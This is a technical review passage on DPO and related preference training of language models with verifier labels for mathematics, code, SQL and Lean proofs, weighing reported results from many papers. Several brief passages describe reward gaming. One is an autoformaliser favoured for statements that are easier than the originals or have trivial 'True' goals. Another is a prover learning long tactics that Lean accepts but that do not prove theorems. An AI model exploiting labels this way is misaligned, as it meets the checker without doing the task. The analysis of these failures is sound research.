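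For a 300-token solution and $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood term raises the chosen response's log-probability with a constant weight of 1/300, or 0.0033. DPO's weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, starts at 0.05 and drops below 0.0033 once the margin $m$ passes about 3.4. The likelihood term is therefore 15 times weaker at the start but stronger on pairs that the policy already separates well. It also raises the probability of an opening that both solutions share, where DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel.

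Lanchantin and colleagues added the same term to semi-online and online DPO in 2025 and found no benefit. Their explanation is that the chosen responses did not become much less likely in their runs, so the term had nothing to correct. They also noted that dividing by length can bias training toward short responses, as it does in GRPO.

Fresh samples are a plausible reason for the difference, since a response the policy has just produced is typical of what it currently writes. But the two groups also used different models and problems, and Lanchantin's group tried the term only in semi-online and online runs. Offline runs of the newer model with and without the term would have settled the question.

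### Choosing and sampling the pairs

When a problem has several correct and several incorrect responses, the experimenter must choose which to pair. Pang and colleagues went through both lists in parallel, restarting either list when it ran out, to use as many responses as possible. Lanchantin and colleagues compared using one random pair per problem with averaging the loss over all possible pairs and saw no substantial change in performance, as one would expect from the algebra of the first update.

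The content of preference pairs may matter more than their number. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) ran DPO on 16,500 pairs, each with one response from S1-32B and one from the smaller model S1-3B. Training on just the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all of them. The best criterion for selecting pairs was step coherence, meaning how well the steps of a solution fit together. According to the paper, the correctness of the final answers does not explain what DPO learned from these pairs.

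An answer checker cannot measure coherence, so this result suggests that verifier labels miss some useful information. But it may not hold for online DPO, where one policy generates both responses and the quality gaps are probably smaller. When the responses come from two different models, the trained policy can also improve by imitating the stronger one.

There is little evidence on sampling temperature, which sets how random the responses are. Pang and colleagues used 0.8 in the first two rounds, then raised it to 1.3 on GSM8K and ARC and to 1.0 on MATH. They did not run a control at a constant temperature, so it is unclear how much of the later gains came from the change. On ARC, the number of pairs kept falling even at the higher temperature. Lanchantin's group used 1.0 throughout.

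Pang and colleagues also did not test the effect of adding a human-written solution when the policy had found none. The effect was probably small, since the method also worked on ARC, which has no human-written solutions to add. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on human solutions gave 63.5% accuracy, slightly less than the 65.2% from fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, and barely raised the probability of the model's correct solutions. This suggests that the human solutions were too unlike the model's own writing for it to learn much from them.

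### Refreshing the models, and when gains stop

Refreshing the model that generates the responses has a much clearer effect. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which initially solved 47.4% of MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Refreshing the generating model every 100 updates gave 58.9%, and refreshing it at every update gave 58.7%. Both of these last figures have standard errors of 1.2 points, so fully online training brought no measurable gain over refreshing every 100 updates.

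The reference model also needed to be updated during online training. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed, responses became drastically shorter and accuracy on held-out problems fell. Faster training made this more likely. They suspect the cause was the distribution of the policy's response lengths, which had one peak at very short responses and another at very long ones, but they tested only one model.

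Training often diverged suddenly even apart from this. Divergence became rarer when the group raised epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that prevents full-sized steps when the gradient is close to zero.

In experiments by Pang and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 17.5 points in the first round of training, then by 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points in the next three. They attribute the slowdown to reusing the same problems in every round. The last gain is about 7 of the 1,319 test problems, which is well within the noise.

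A loss of variety in the responses may add to the slowdown. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, and saw it fall sharply in all their semi-online and online runs on mathematics, including those with GRPO. A model with low entropy tends to repeat the same solution, so groups with both right and wrong responses become rarer. The researchers tried rewarding higher entropy directly but found entropy hard to keep stable.

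### Pairs that branch partway through a solution

A verifier label applies to a whole solution, although the mistake may be in a single line. One remedy is to pair two continuations of the same opening. Let $h$ be the shared opening and let $a$ and $b$ be the better and the worse continuation. The probability of a whole solution is the probability of $h$ times that of what follows, so $h$ drops out of the margin:

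$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid x, h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x, h)}$$

The two continuations can be single steps. An answer checker cannot grade an unfinished solution, so researchers let a model complete the solution several times from each step and count the correct answers. If 6 of 8 completions succeed after step $a$ and only 2 of 8 after step $b$, then $a$ becomes the chosen step. The counts are noisy. With 8 completions and a true success rate of 50%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

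The counts also measure how well the model continues from a step, rather than whether the step is sound. A wrong step gets a high count if the model usually corrects the error, and a valid step gets a low count if it leads to a method the model often applies incorrectly.

Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, used such counts to rank whole solutions, a method they call pDPO. They trained a process reward model, which scores individual steps, to predict the counts, then multiplied the step scores to score each solution. They added pairs of correct solutions with clearly different scores to the usual pairs of right and wrong solutions. The reward model provided the labels for these added pairs, but it was itself trained using an answer checker.

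The extra pairs made little difference in mathematics. Gemma-2B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 50.6% under ordinary DPO to 52.8%, but its accuracy on MATH fell from 16.0% to 15.7%. The stronger DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct stayed level on GSM8K and gained half a point on MATH. Jiao and colleagues averaged all these scores over three runs.

They also evaluated the reasoning itself, which few of these experiments do. They had GPT-4 compare solutions to 261 logic questions that models trained with DPO and pDPO had both answered correctly. It rated the pDPO solution better overall in about 68% of cases and more reasonable in 52.5%. This is some evidence of better reasoning, but it depends on GPT-4's judgments. The overall preference may also partly reflect length, because conciseness was one of the qualities GPT-4 rated. Multiplying step scores favours short solutions, since each extra step lowers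 the product.

Step-DPO (Lai et al., 2024) trains on single steps. It keeps the correct steps before the first mistake and pairs the mistaken step with a correct replacement, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains. *Full-Step-DPO* extends this by giving every step a reward. *CPL* (2024) argues that methods built around the first error explore too few lines of reasoning, and it builds estimates of how much each step helps into the DPO loss.

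The step labels in Step-DPO can come from different sources. According to a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the original method used a stronger language model to tell right steps from wrong ones, so its labels are judge labels. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a version of Step-DPO as a baseline, with step labels from a process reward model trained on 8 sampled completions per step.

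Tree-search methods produce step pairs as a by-product, because they generate several candidates for each step and discard most of them. In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) generated 10 candidates per step and kept the best 5. They labelled each step on the final path as preferred over its discarded alternatives. The model rated its own steps as "likely" or "impossible" to help, without an answer key, so these are judge labels too. Accuracy rose by 4.3% on average across seven datasets, only one of which was arithmetic.

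Solutions in which the policy calls a tool, such as a Python interpreter, can also branch partway through. The policy does not write the tool's output, so the log-probabilities in the margin should cover only the tokens the policy writes. The verifier can still check the final answer.

### Models with long reasoning traces

The case for step-level pairs is stronger for models that write thousands of tokens before answering, because a single label then applies to all of them. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) located the first error by hand in 100 traces with wrong answers and found that its position varied widely.

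In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. They split each trace into steps, sampled 4 completions after every step, and picked the step that raised the success rate most. From there they generated one correct and one incorrect continuation to form a pair. DPO on these pairs reached 86.8% on MATH-500, compared with 82.4% for DPO on whole solutions. On AIME 2024 the figures were 26.7% and 20.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

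The choice of step seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to PPO, accuracy on MATH rose from 79.6% to nearly 88%, but branching at a random step gave 79.9%. They also asked 50 students to pick the critical step from four options in each of five problems. Between 44% and 88% agreed with the method, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Four completions per step give noisy estimates of the success rate. Even if every step had a true success rate of 50%, the difference between two neighbouring estimates would have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so the largest rise in a long trace is partly due to chance. Accuracy improved with more completions, up to about 12 per step. Searching for critical steps made data preparation take 1.8 times as long.

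The baseline in this experiment is a bigger concern. Yu and colleagues measured 71.6% on MATH-500 for the untrained model, while DeepSeek reported 92.8% for the same model at release. A tight limit on response length could explain the gap. In that case, training may have raised the score partly by teaching the model to finish within the limit, and less of the gain may come from better reasoning. All the DPO pairs came from the starting model, so the experiment was offline.

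Xiong and colleagues made the procedure iterative. They first fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 80,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. In each round of DPO, they took about 3,000 new prompts, chose 4 positions in the solution to each, and generated 2 candidate steps per position. They used the current policy both to generate the candidates and as that round's reference model. To score each candidate, they generated 8 completions, usually with a small, fast model, and used them to estimate the candidate's chance of leading to a correct answer. Each round therefore required roughly 192,000 completions to produce at most 12,000 preference pairs.

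They kept a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimated success rates differed by more than 0.4, so one rate had to be at least about 1.5 times the other. Their estimates also use a learned model of likely success, but on counts alone, three successes against two would pass and eight against six would not. The rule therefore favours positions where success is rare and one lucky completion can decide the label.

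Xiong and colleagues report higher accuracy than fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces or using several reinforcement learning and preference methods with the same amount of data. Their system also has a separate planner that writes a short description of each step before the policy carries it out, so the overall comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from the step pairs.

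## Training experiments with code execution and proof checking

An answer checker returns a single bit for each solution, but running a program gives more information. The program may fail to compile, crash, or give wrong outputs on some of the tests. Timing can also show which of two correct programs is faster. To form preference pairs for DPO, a pairing rule has to rank programs using all of these results.

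Many researchers have trained coding models using PPO with a four-level reward. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao et al., 2024) cites a 2022 version that gives a program +1 if it passes every test, −0.3 if it fails any test, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. The same levels could rank programs for DPO.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, or None if the list is empty, and the five tests are [3, 1, 2], [5], [4, 4], [−2, −7] and the empty list.

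- Program A calls Python's built-in `max`. It passes the first four tests and crashes on the empty list.
- Program B starts from 0 and keeps any larger number it finds. It passes the first three tests and wrongly returns 0 on the other two.
- Program C always returns None, so it passes only the last test.

| Pairing rule | Pairs (chosen over rejected) |
|---|---|
| Chosen passes all five tests, rejected does not | none |
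| Chosen passes more tests | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| Chosen passes at least two more tests | A over C, B over C |
| Chosen passes every test the rejected one passes, and at least one other | A over B |
| Chosen has the higher four-level reward | B over A, C over A |

No program is correct, so the strict rule in the first row skips the problem. The other rules produce pairs, but the chosen program is wrong in all of them. The four-level reward ranks Program A below Program C because A crashes and C does not. Yet A needs one more line to be correct, while C ignores its input. Counting passed tests avoids that mistake here, but it gives extra weight to whatever the suite tests most often. Graded rules are most useful on problems that the policy never fully solves, where the strict rule produces no pairs.

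Run time can also rank two correct programs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such method, CodeDPO, which builds preference pairs for efficiency as well as correctness. Timings vary between runs, so ranking programs this way requires a minimum difference in run time.

### DPO on programming problems

Miao and colleagues used the strict rule. They collected problems and tests from programming sites including LeetCode and Codeforces, and had the policy write 8 programs for each problem. They then drew one passing and one failing program at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They trained three coding models with about 7 billion parameters each and tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same problems.

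| Pass@1 (%) | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeQwen1.5 7B** | 78.3 | 66.7 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuned on chosen programs | 76.7 | 66.7 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
| DPO on its own programs | 80.4 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| DPO on DeepSeek-Coder's programs | 79.9 | 68.3 | 86.0 | 79.9 |
| **DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B** | 74.3 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned on chosen programs | 71.7 | 63.5 | 76.8 | 70.1 |
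| DPO on its own programs | 76.5 | 67.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| DPO on CodeQwen's programs | 73.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 69.5 |
| **CodeLlama-Instruct 7B** | 54.8 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 32.3 |
| Fine-tuned on chosen programs | 55.6 | 45.5 | 36.0 | 30.5 |
| DPO on its own programs | 57.1 | 46.6 | 42.7 | 34.8 |

DPO on a model's own programs raised all 12 scores, but the individual gains are small. CodeQwen solved 8 more of HumanEval's 164 problems, and DeepSeek-Coder solved 3 more. Miao and colleagues write that fine-tuning on the chosen programs also helped, but in their results nine scores fell, two stayed the same and one rose. Fine-tuning is therefore a weaker baseline here than in Pang's experiment on GSM8K, where fine-tuning on correct solutions added almost 10 points.

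CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder both did worse when trained on each other's preference pairs than on their own, and DeepSeek-Coder fell below its starting score on three of the four benchmarks. This may not be only because a different model wrote the programs. The two datasets probably also covered different problems, because the problems on which some programs passed and others failed would not have been the same for both models. Miao and colleagues call the models' own pairs "on-policy", but each model generated its programs once, before training, so this was offline DPO. The experiment does not test whether generating new pairs during training helps.

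Miao and colleagues argue that DPO suits code better than PPO because it learns finer distinctions than the four-level reward. As evidence, they show pairs of wrong programs that receive the same reward but different implicit rewards under DPO, where the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in log-probability. One of these pairs undermines the argument. The problem asks whether reversing a number's digits twice gives the original number. Both programs return True for zero and the last digit for anything else, so they behave identically, but one is written out in more lines. Their implicit rewards differ by 0.74, which can only reflect how the code is written. Miao and colleagues did not run PPO, and in a 2024 comparison on programming contests, DPO performed worse than PPO.

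### Finding the faulty function

If a program has four functions and one is wrong, the strict rule rejects all four. Nechnech and colleagues tested each function separately. A 32-billion-parameter coding model first split a reference solution into functions, and they kept the new version only if it still passed the original tests. The same model wrote tests for each function. The policy then received the program with the function bodies removed and filled them in 8 times. They tested each of the policy's functions by inserting it alone into the reference program, so that errors in the others could not affect the result.

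They trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which labels single responses as good or bad and does not need pairs. Let $r$ be the change in the response's log-probability from the reference model, as in DPO, and let $z$ be an estimate of the policy's average drift. Leaving out adjustable weights, the KTO loss is

$$\ell_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z)) \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))$$

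Training raises $r$ for good responses and lowers it for bad ones. Nechnech and colleagues apply this loss once to the whole program and again to each function, where $r_i$ counts only the tokens of function $i$. For a program with $n$ functions, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\text{program}) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \ell(\text{function}_i)$$

where the sum runs over the functions that have usable tests, and $\lambda = 1$ worked best. They describe the method as penalising only the faulty function in a failing program, but the formula does not quite do this. With four functions and the same $\beta$ and weights at both levels, the program's loss pushes every token down with strength 1 at the start of training. The function losses push the three correct functions up with strength 0.25 and the faulty one down by the same amount. The correct functions still go down with strength 0.75, compared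 with 1.25 for the faulty one.

The group's largest reported improvements are about 27% in relative terms. On BigCodeBench Hard, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct rose from 10.1% to 12.8%, solving 19 of the 148 programming tasks instead of 15. DPO and KTO with labels for whole programs each solved 17. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 10.0% to 12.7%, compared with 11.2% for DPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no gain over DPO on LiveCodeBench and did worse on MBPP. However, the advantage over KTO on the two harder benchmarks held across three training runs with different random seeds.

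A repair experiment gives stronger evidence that the functions labelled bad are really faulty. The group took failing programs that contained both good and bad functions and replaced the functions labelled bad with their reference versions. After this change, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled good repaired 1.2%.

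For each model, more than a thousand training programs passed the full test suite even though one of their functions failed its own tests. Such a function may mishandle an input that it never receives in the full suite. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored these conflicting labels, the 3-billion-parameter model fell back to 17 solved tasks on BigCodeBench Hard. This suggests that the function tests help mainly by adding information that the full suite lacks, although the difference is only two tasks.

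Target-DPO, one of the group's baselines, instead uses pairs of programs from before and after a bug fix, and applies the DPO loss only to the tokens that changed. This removes the gradients that plain DPO leaves on shared code after the first change. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Target-DPO scored 10.8% on BigCodeBench Hard, lower than plain DPO, and 11.2% on LiveCodeBench, the same as plain DPO. Comparing Target-DPO with the function-level method does not isolate the effect of the loss, because Target-DPO used 59,000 pairs from a different source, while the function-level method used at most 11,440 programs.

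DPO itself could also use function labels. Two versions of a function in the same surrounding program form a pair, much like the branching solutions in mathematics.

### Database queries

A verifier can check a policy's SQL database query by running it and a reference query on the same database and comparing the results, so two differently written queries can both be correct. *ExCoT* (Zhai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this check to train Llama-3.1 70B to answer questions about databases.

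They started with up to 32 solutions per question from GPT-4o, each with written reasoning and a final query. They fine-tuned Llama on the correct solutions, then ran one round of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect GPT-4o solutions. They then ran two more rounds of DPO, each on new solutions from the model they were training.

| Share of questions answered correctly (%) | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
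| Starting model, without written reasoning | 57.4 | 78.8 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's correct solutions | 58.1 | 81.4 |
| After DPO on GPT-4o's pairs | 66.3 | 82.5 |
| After two rounds of DPO on its own pairs | 68.5 | 86.6 |

Written reasoning mattered a great deal. When the model wrote only the query, it scored 62.0% on BIRD after fine-tuning and 60.0% after DPO. Zhai and colleagues suggest that without intermediate steps, the model cannot learn from the feedback where its logic failed. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, since a correct and an incorrect query for the same question may differ by a single column name.

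Their test of pair selection fits that second explanation, at least for GPT-4o's solutions. Pairing the right and wrong solutions whose text differed most gave 66.3% on BIRD, random pairing gave 64.1%, and pairing the most similar ones gave 62.0%. With the model's own solutions, pairing the most similar ones did best, but all three methods scored within a point of one another.

Replacing the round on GPT-4o's pairs with a third round on the model's own pairs lowered the final BIRD score from 68.5% to 67.1%. So pairs from another model helped slightly here, although they hurt DeepSeek-Coder in Miao's experiment. One likely reason is that Zhai and colleagues had first fine-tuned Llama on GPT-4o's solutions, so its solutions already resembled GPT-4o's.

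Sampling new solutions from the updated model can make hard questions usable for training. On one BIRD question about school test scores, all 32 of GPT-4o's attempts failed, so the question yielded no preference pair. After DPO on GPT-4o's pairs from other questions, the new model got 1 of 32 right, and after a round on its own pairs it got 5. But the total number of pairs fell from more than 2,000 at the start to about 560 in a third round on the model's own solutions, and the later rounds brought little or no improvement.

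Zhai and colleagues left online DPO, PPO and GRPO for later work. Two months after *ExCoT*, their company, Snowflake, released a system trained with GRPO and a simple reward for correct query results. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) reports that the system's 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.8% on the BIRD test set, compared with 68.5% for the 70-billion-parameter ExCoT model, and that its 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the ExCoT model. The improvement may not be due to GRPO. A survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), notes that the newer system also used carefully filtered data and started from models already trained for SQL, and *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* lists data filtering as one of the main reasons for its results.

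The survey reports that Databricks also uses reinforcement learning for SQL, with rewards from running the queries. According to the survey, the advantage of this method is that it needs no learned reward model. DPO with verifier labels does not need one either.

### Whole proofs and single steps

Proofs in Lean consist of tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. At each point Lean displays the proof state, which lists the known facts and the open goals. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

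Lean's verdicts can label pairs of whole proofs or pairs of single tactics. As with a pair of programs, the label on a pair of whole proofs does not show which line of the rejected proof is wrong. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, released in 2024, learned from verdicts on whole proofs through GRPO.

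For a tactic-level pair, the prompt is the proof state and the two responses are alternative next tactics, one that Lean can apply and one that produces an error. The DPO loss is unchanged. Tactics are short and Lean checks each one immediately, so a single theorem can yield many pairs even if the policy never finishes the proof.

But Lean accepts any legal step, including useless ones. For example, it always accepts the tactic `exfalso`, which replaces the open goal with proving a contradiction. Unless the known facts contradict each other, the proof can no longer be completed from there. A policy can also keep adding true but irrelevant facts forever.

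### Accepted steps that lead nowhere

Rajaee and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained ReProver, an existing model that proposes tactics. At each state of a human-written proof, they took the model's 8 most likely tactics, added the human one if it was missing, and ran each in Lean. They paired rejected tactics with accepted ones. The offline run used 251,000 pairs from the starting model. In the run they call online, they refreshed the generating model every 50 updates, a schedule Lanchantin's group would call semi-online.

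The DPO rows in the table use pairs in which the policy ranked the refused tactic above the accepted one. With other ways of pairing, offline DPO proved 33% to 36% of the theorems and online DPO 50% to 51%.

| | Theorems proved (%) | Proposed tactics that Lean accepts (%) | Average tactic length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.8 | 40.8 | 22 |
| Offline DPO | 31.3 | 35.7 | 116 |
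| Online DPO | 50.9 | 44.8 | 27 |
| GRPO | 53.2 | 51.0 | 20 |

After online DPO, Lean accepted more of the model's tactics, as the labels were meant to achieve, but the model proved fewer theorems than before training. Rajaee and colleagues believe that length and validity happened to be correlated in the preference pairs, and that this taught the model to write longer tactics that were not necessarily useful. Tactics grew to five times their original length in the offline run, where Lean accepted fewer of them, but grew only slightly in the online run, which used fresh samples.

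For GRPO, the group used a reward that also counts open goals. If $d$ is the number of goals before a tactic minus the number after it, an accepted tactic earns

$$2\ln\left(1 + e^{d/2}\right)$$

and a refused one earns 0. A tactic that closes one goal earns 1.95, one that leaves the number unchanged earns 1.39, and one that adds a goal earns 0.95. This favours visible progress over steps that are merely legal, and it needs no complete proof. But the count ignores how hard the goals are. `exfalso` earns 1.39 because it swaps one goal for another. Induction, which splits a goal into a base case and an inductive step, earns only 0.95, although it may be the only way forward.

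Rajaee and colleagues credit GRPO with avoiding pairs and using more informative feedback. Their experiment does not separate the effects of these advantages, because only GRPO received the goal counts. DPO could also have used the counts, by pairing an accepted tactic that closes a goal with one that does not. The gain over the starting model is less than half a point, so the benefit from the counts may be very small.

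Taking the chosen tactic from a finished proof is safer. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) did this in *BFS-Prover*, where they searched for proofs with a 7-billion-parameter model. For each state on a successful path, they paired the tactic that led to the proof with one that caused a Lean error in the same state. The rejected tactics therefore include none that Lean accepts but that lead to a dead end. `exfalso` causes no error, so training on these pairs never directly discourages it.

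Adding a round of DPO after fine-tuning gave Xin and colleagues' model a tiny gain on MiniF2F, whose test set has 244 formalised problems, mostly from competitions. The share proved rose from 64.58% to 64.98% with 64 search attempts per problem, and from 70.38% to 70.83% with 2,048. Each gain is about one problem, while results varied by 3 to 4 points between repeated searches. The group emphasises that DPO was ahead at every number of attempts, but these comparisons all use the same two trained models, so they are not independent confirmations.

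The strength of the penalty may have limited the effect. Xin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, a hundred times the usual value in the mathematics experiments. With this setting, once the chosen tactic becomes about 65% more likely relative to the rejected one, the margin reaches 5 and the pair has almost no further influence. They recommend DPO when a round of search has produced little new data, because DPO also learns from the errors, and fine-tuning on successful proofs when there is plenty.

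In *CuDIP*, Shi, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether a legal step is a good one. They applied each candidate tactic, started 10 proof searches from the resulting state, and scored the tactic by the share that succeeded. A legal tactic from which no search succeeds scores 0 and can become a rejected tactic. The searches take a lot of compute, so in each round the group ran them on only 2,000 states and trained a language model on the results to score the rest. Most labels therefore came from the model's predictions of search results, and only the searches themselves were checked by Lean.

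Shi and colleagues also ordered the training from easy to hard over four rounds. The first round used states one step from the end of a human-written proof, the second used states two steps away, and so on. Mathstral-7B's score on the MiniF2F test set rose from 34.4% after fine-tuning to 38.5%, or 10 more problems solved. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.3% to 36.8%, and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini from 32.7% to 36.4%. These scores are far below those of BFS-Prover, but each model had only one search of up to five minutes per problem.

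Little of the gain seems to come from the scores. Mathstral proved 35.6% of the test problems when trained on pairs built without the scores and 36.0% with them, a difference of one problem. Training in four separate rounds mattered more, since combining the same four levels of difficulty in a single round gave 36.4%, two points less than training in sequence. The sequential version also refreshed the policy's samples and the reference model between rounds, so the benefit may not come from starting with easy states.

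### Pairs of formal statements

A prover needs theorems stated in Lean, but most mathematics is written in ordinary language. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained an autoformaliser, a model that translates problems into Lean, first with GRPO and then with DPO. They chose GRPO because it compares several candidates and remains stable by staying near a reference model. A translation earned one point if Lean could read it and another if a language model judged that it kept the meaning.

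In the second stage, which used DPO, the autoformaliser generated several translations of each problem, and those that passed both checks went to a prover. Translations for which the prover found a valid proof became chosen responses, and the rest became rejected responses. The group preferred DPO for this stage because it makes efficient use of stored samples, but noted that it needs a strong starting model to supply good candidates.

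The table gives the share of problems for which a prover found a proof of the translated statement within 32 attempts. Gaokao-Formal contains 488 proof problems from China's university entrance examination.

| Prover | MiniF2F, before and after DPO (%) | Gaokao-Formal, before and after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 52.4 → 52.8 | 11.2 → 11.6 |
| Kimina-Prover | 60.2 → 63.1 | 13.9 → 16.1 |
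| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 61.9 → 63.9 | 14.9 → 16.8 |
| Mathesis-Prover | 63.5 → 64.3 | 15.6 → 18.0 |

All eight scores rose, but a higher score does not necessarily mean a better translation. The labels favour statements that a prover can prove, and a translation may be provable because it is easier than the original problem. On Gaokao-Formal, Mathesis-Prover proved 18.0% of the machine-translated statements but only 13.7% of the versions checked by human experts. Yu, Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because the experts spelled out every assumption in a style the provers had rarely seen. They also acknowledge that some wrong translations may have passed their check of meaning.

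That check is a separate scoring system, also based on language models. It rated 45% of first translations on Gaokao-Formal as acceptable before DPO and 50% after, which is some evidence that the translations became more faithful. But it sometimes accepted statements that listed all of a problem's conditions and then gave only "True" as the goal to prove, which is trivial. The group left these statements out of its final results. In training, a label that depends on finding a proof would favour such statements whenever the check of meaning missed them.

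## Training experiments without an answer key

Most mathematics problems and programming tasks come without a trusted answer or test suite. Writing one requires solving the problem first, which is slow and expensive when the problem is hard. To use such problems for DPO, researchers construct pseudo-labels, which are correctness labels made without a trusted answer key. These can come from agreement among the model's own solutions, or from answers and tests written by a language model. Researchers then pair the solutions and compute the DPO loss as they would with trusted labels.

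### Majority voting

Suppose a coat costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The right answer is $50. A common mistake is to add 20% back onto 40, which gives $48. Majority voting with 16 samples works like this:

1. Sample 16 solutions and extract the final answers. Say nine are 50, five are 48 and two are 32.
2. Take the most common answer, 50, as the key.
3. Label the nine solutions that match it correct and the other seven incorrect.
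4. Draw a pair from the 63 possible combinations.

All 63 pairs are labelled correctly here. Now suppose a weaker model gives 48 nine times and 50 five times. The key becomes 48, so the chosen response is wrong in all 63 pairs. In 45 of them the rejected response is correct, and in the other 18 both responses are wrong.

The vote relies on wrong answers being spread out. A model that is right only 30% of the time can still produce a correct key if its wrong answers are all different. More samples make the vote more reliable in that case, but less reliable when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 40% of solutions are right and 60% share the same wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote among 16 samples about 14% of the time, and a vote among 64 only about 4% of the time.

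### Weighting pairs by the size of the vote

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) takes the chosen response from the most common answer and the rejected one from the least common. For the weaker model above, this would make 48 the chosen answer and 32 the rejected one. The chosen response would still be wrong, but training would not make the correct solutions less likely.

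They sampled 8 solutions per problem and usually dropped the problem if no answer got at least half of the votes. They multiplied the loss for each remaining pair by

$$w = \frac{v_c - v_r}{k}$$

where $v_c$ and $v_r$ are the votes for the chosen and the rejected answer and $k$ is the number of solutions. A vote of 6 against 1 gives a weight of 0.625, and 4 against 2 gives 0.25. The loss is otherwise the one that Pang's group used, including the added likelihood term.

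The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model after two rounds of each method. "Single" means one response per problem, and "vote" means the most common answer among eight.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, vote | MATH, single | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions that won the vote | 56.7 | 62.6 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
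| DPO on votes, all weights equal to 1 | 62.6 | 69.9 | 18.7 | 25.6 |
| DPO on votes, weighted | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| Pang's method with the answer key | 64.3 | 72.6 | 20.3 | 26.9 |

With single responses, training on weighted votes scored within 0.6 points of training on the answer key on both benchmarks. But the voting run also trained on problems that a model had written, which supplied about 5,100 of its 6,500 pairs in the second round on GSM8K, while the run with the key had only the original problems. When Prasad and colleagues combined the keyed problems with generated ones labelled by vote, the GSM8K score rose to 66.6%. The extra problems therefore explain some of why the voting run scored so close to the run with the key.

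Training with the answer key also has a larger advantage when the trained models answer by voting, at 1.5 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH. In a repeat with Llama-3.1 8B, the model trained on votes scored slightly higher than the one trained with the key on MATH with single responses, 23.2% to 22.9%, but 2.2 points lower when both models voted. On GSM8K, it scored 4.5 points lower with voting. This suggests that training on votes mainly makes a model more likely to give its most common answer on the first attempt, and changes that answer less than training with a key does.

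Weighting the loss added about one point in the second round. Prasad and colleagues write that the weighted loss did better in every case, but on MATH the unweighted model scored a point higher under voting.

The threshold for keeping a problem had a larger effect. The accuracy gap in the table is the share of chosen responses that are correct minus the share of rejected responses that are correct. The group measured it on MATH using the real answers.

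| Votes required | Accuracy gap (points) | Pairs | MATH accuracy after one round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 6,700 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 44 | 2,400 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 57 | 1,800 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 68 | 700 | 14.8 |

The labels were most accurate at 70%, but the model barely improved on its starting score of 14.5%. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the 700 pairs were too few and too similar.

### Voting on the output of each test

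Two correct programs seldom have the same text, so a vote on code has to compare their outputs. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a language model write about ten test inputs per problem. They ran sampled programs on each input and took the most common output as the expected one. Voting on answers to a mathematics problem is the special case with one test and no input.

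Voting separately on each input can produce a correct test suite even if every program has a bug. Suppose each of three programs fails on a different one of three inputs. On each input, two programs give the correct output, so the vote makes all three expected outputs correct, although no program passes the whole suite.

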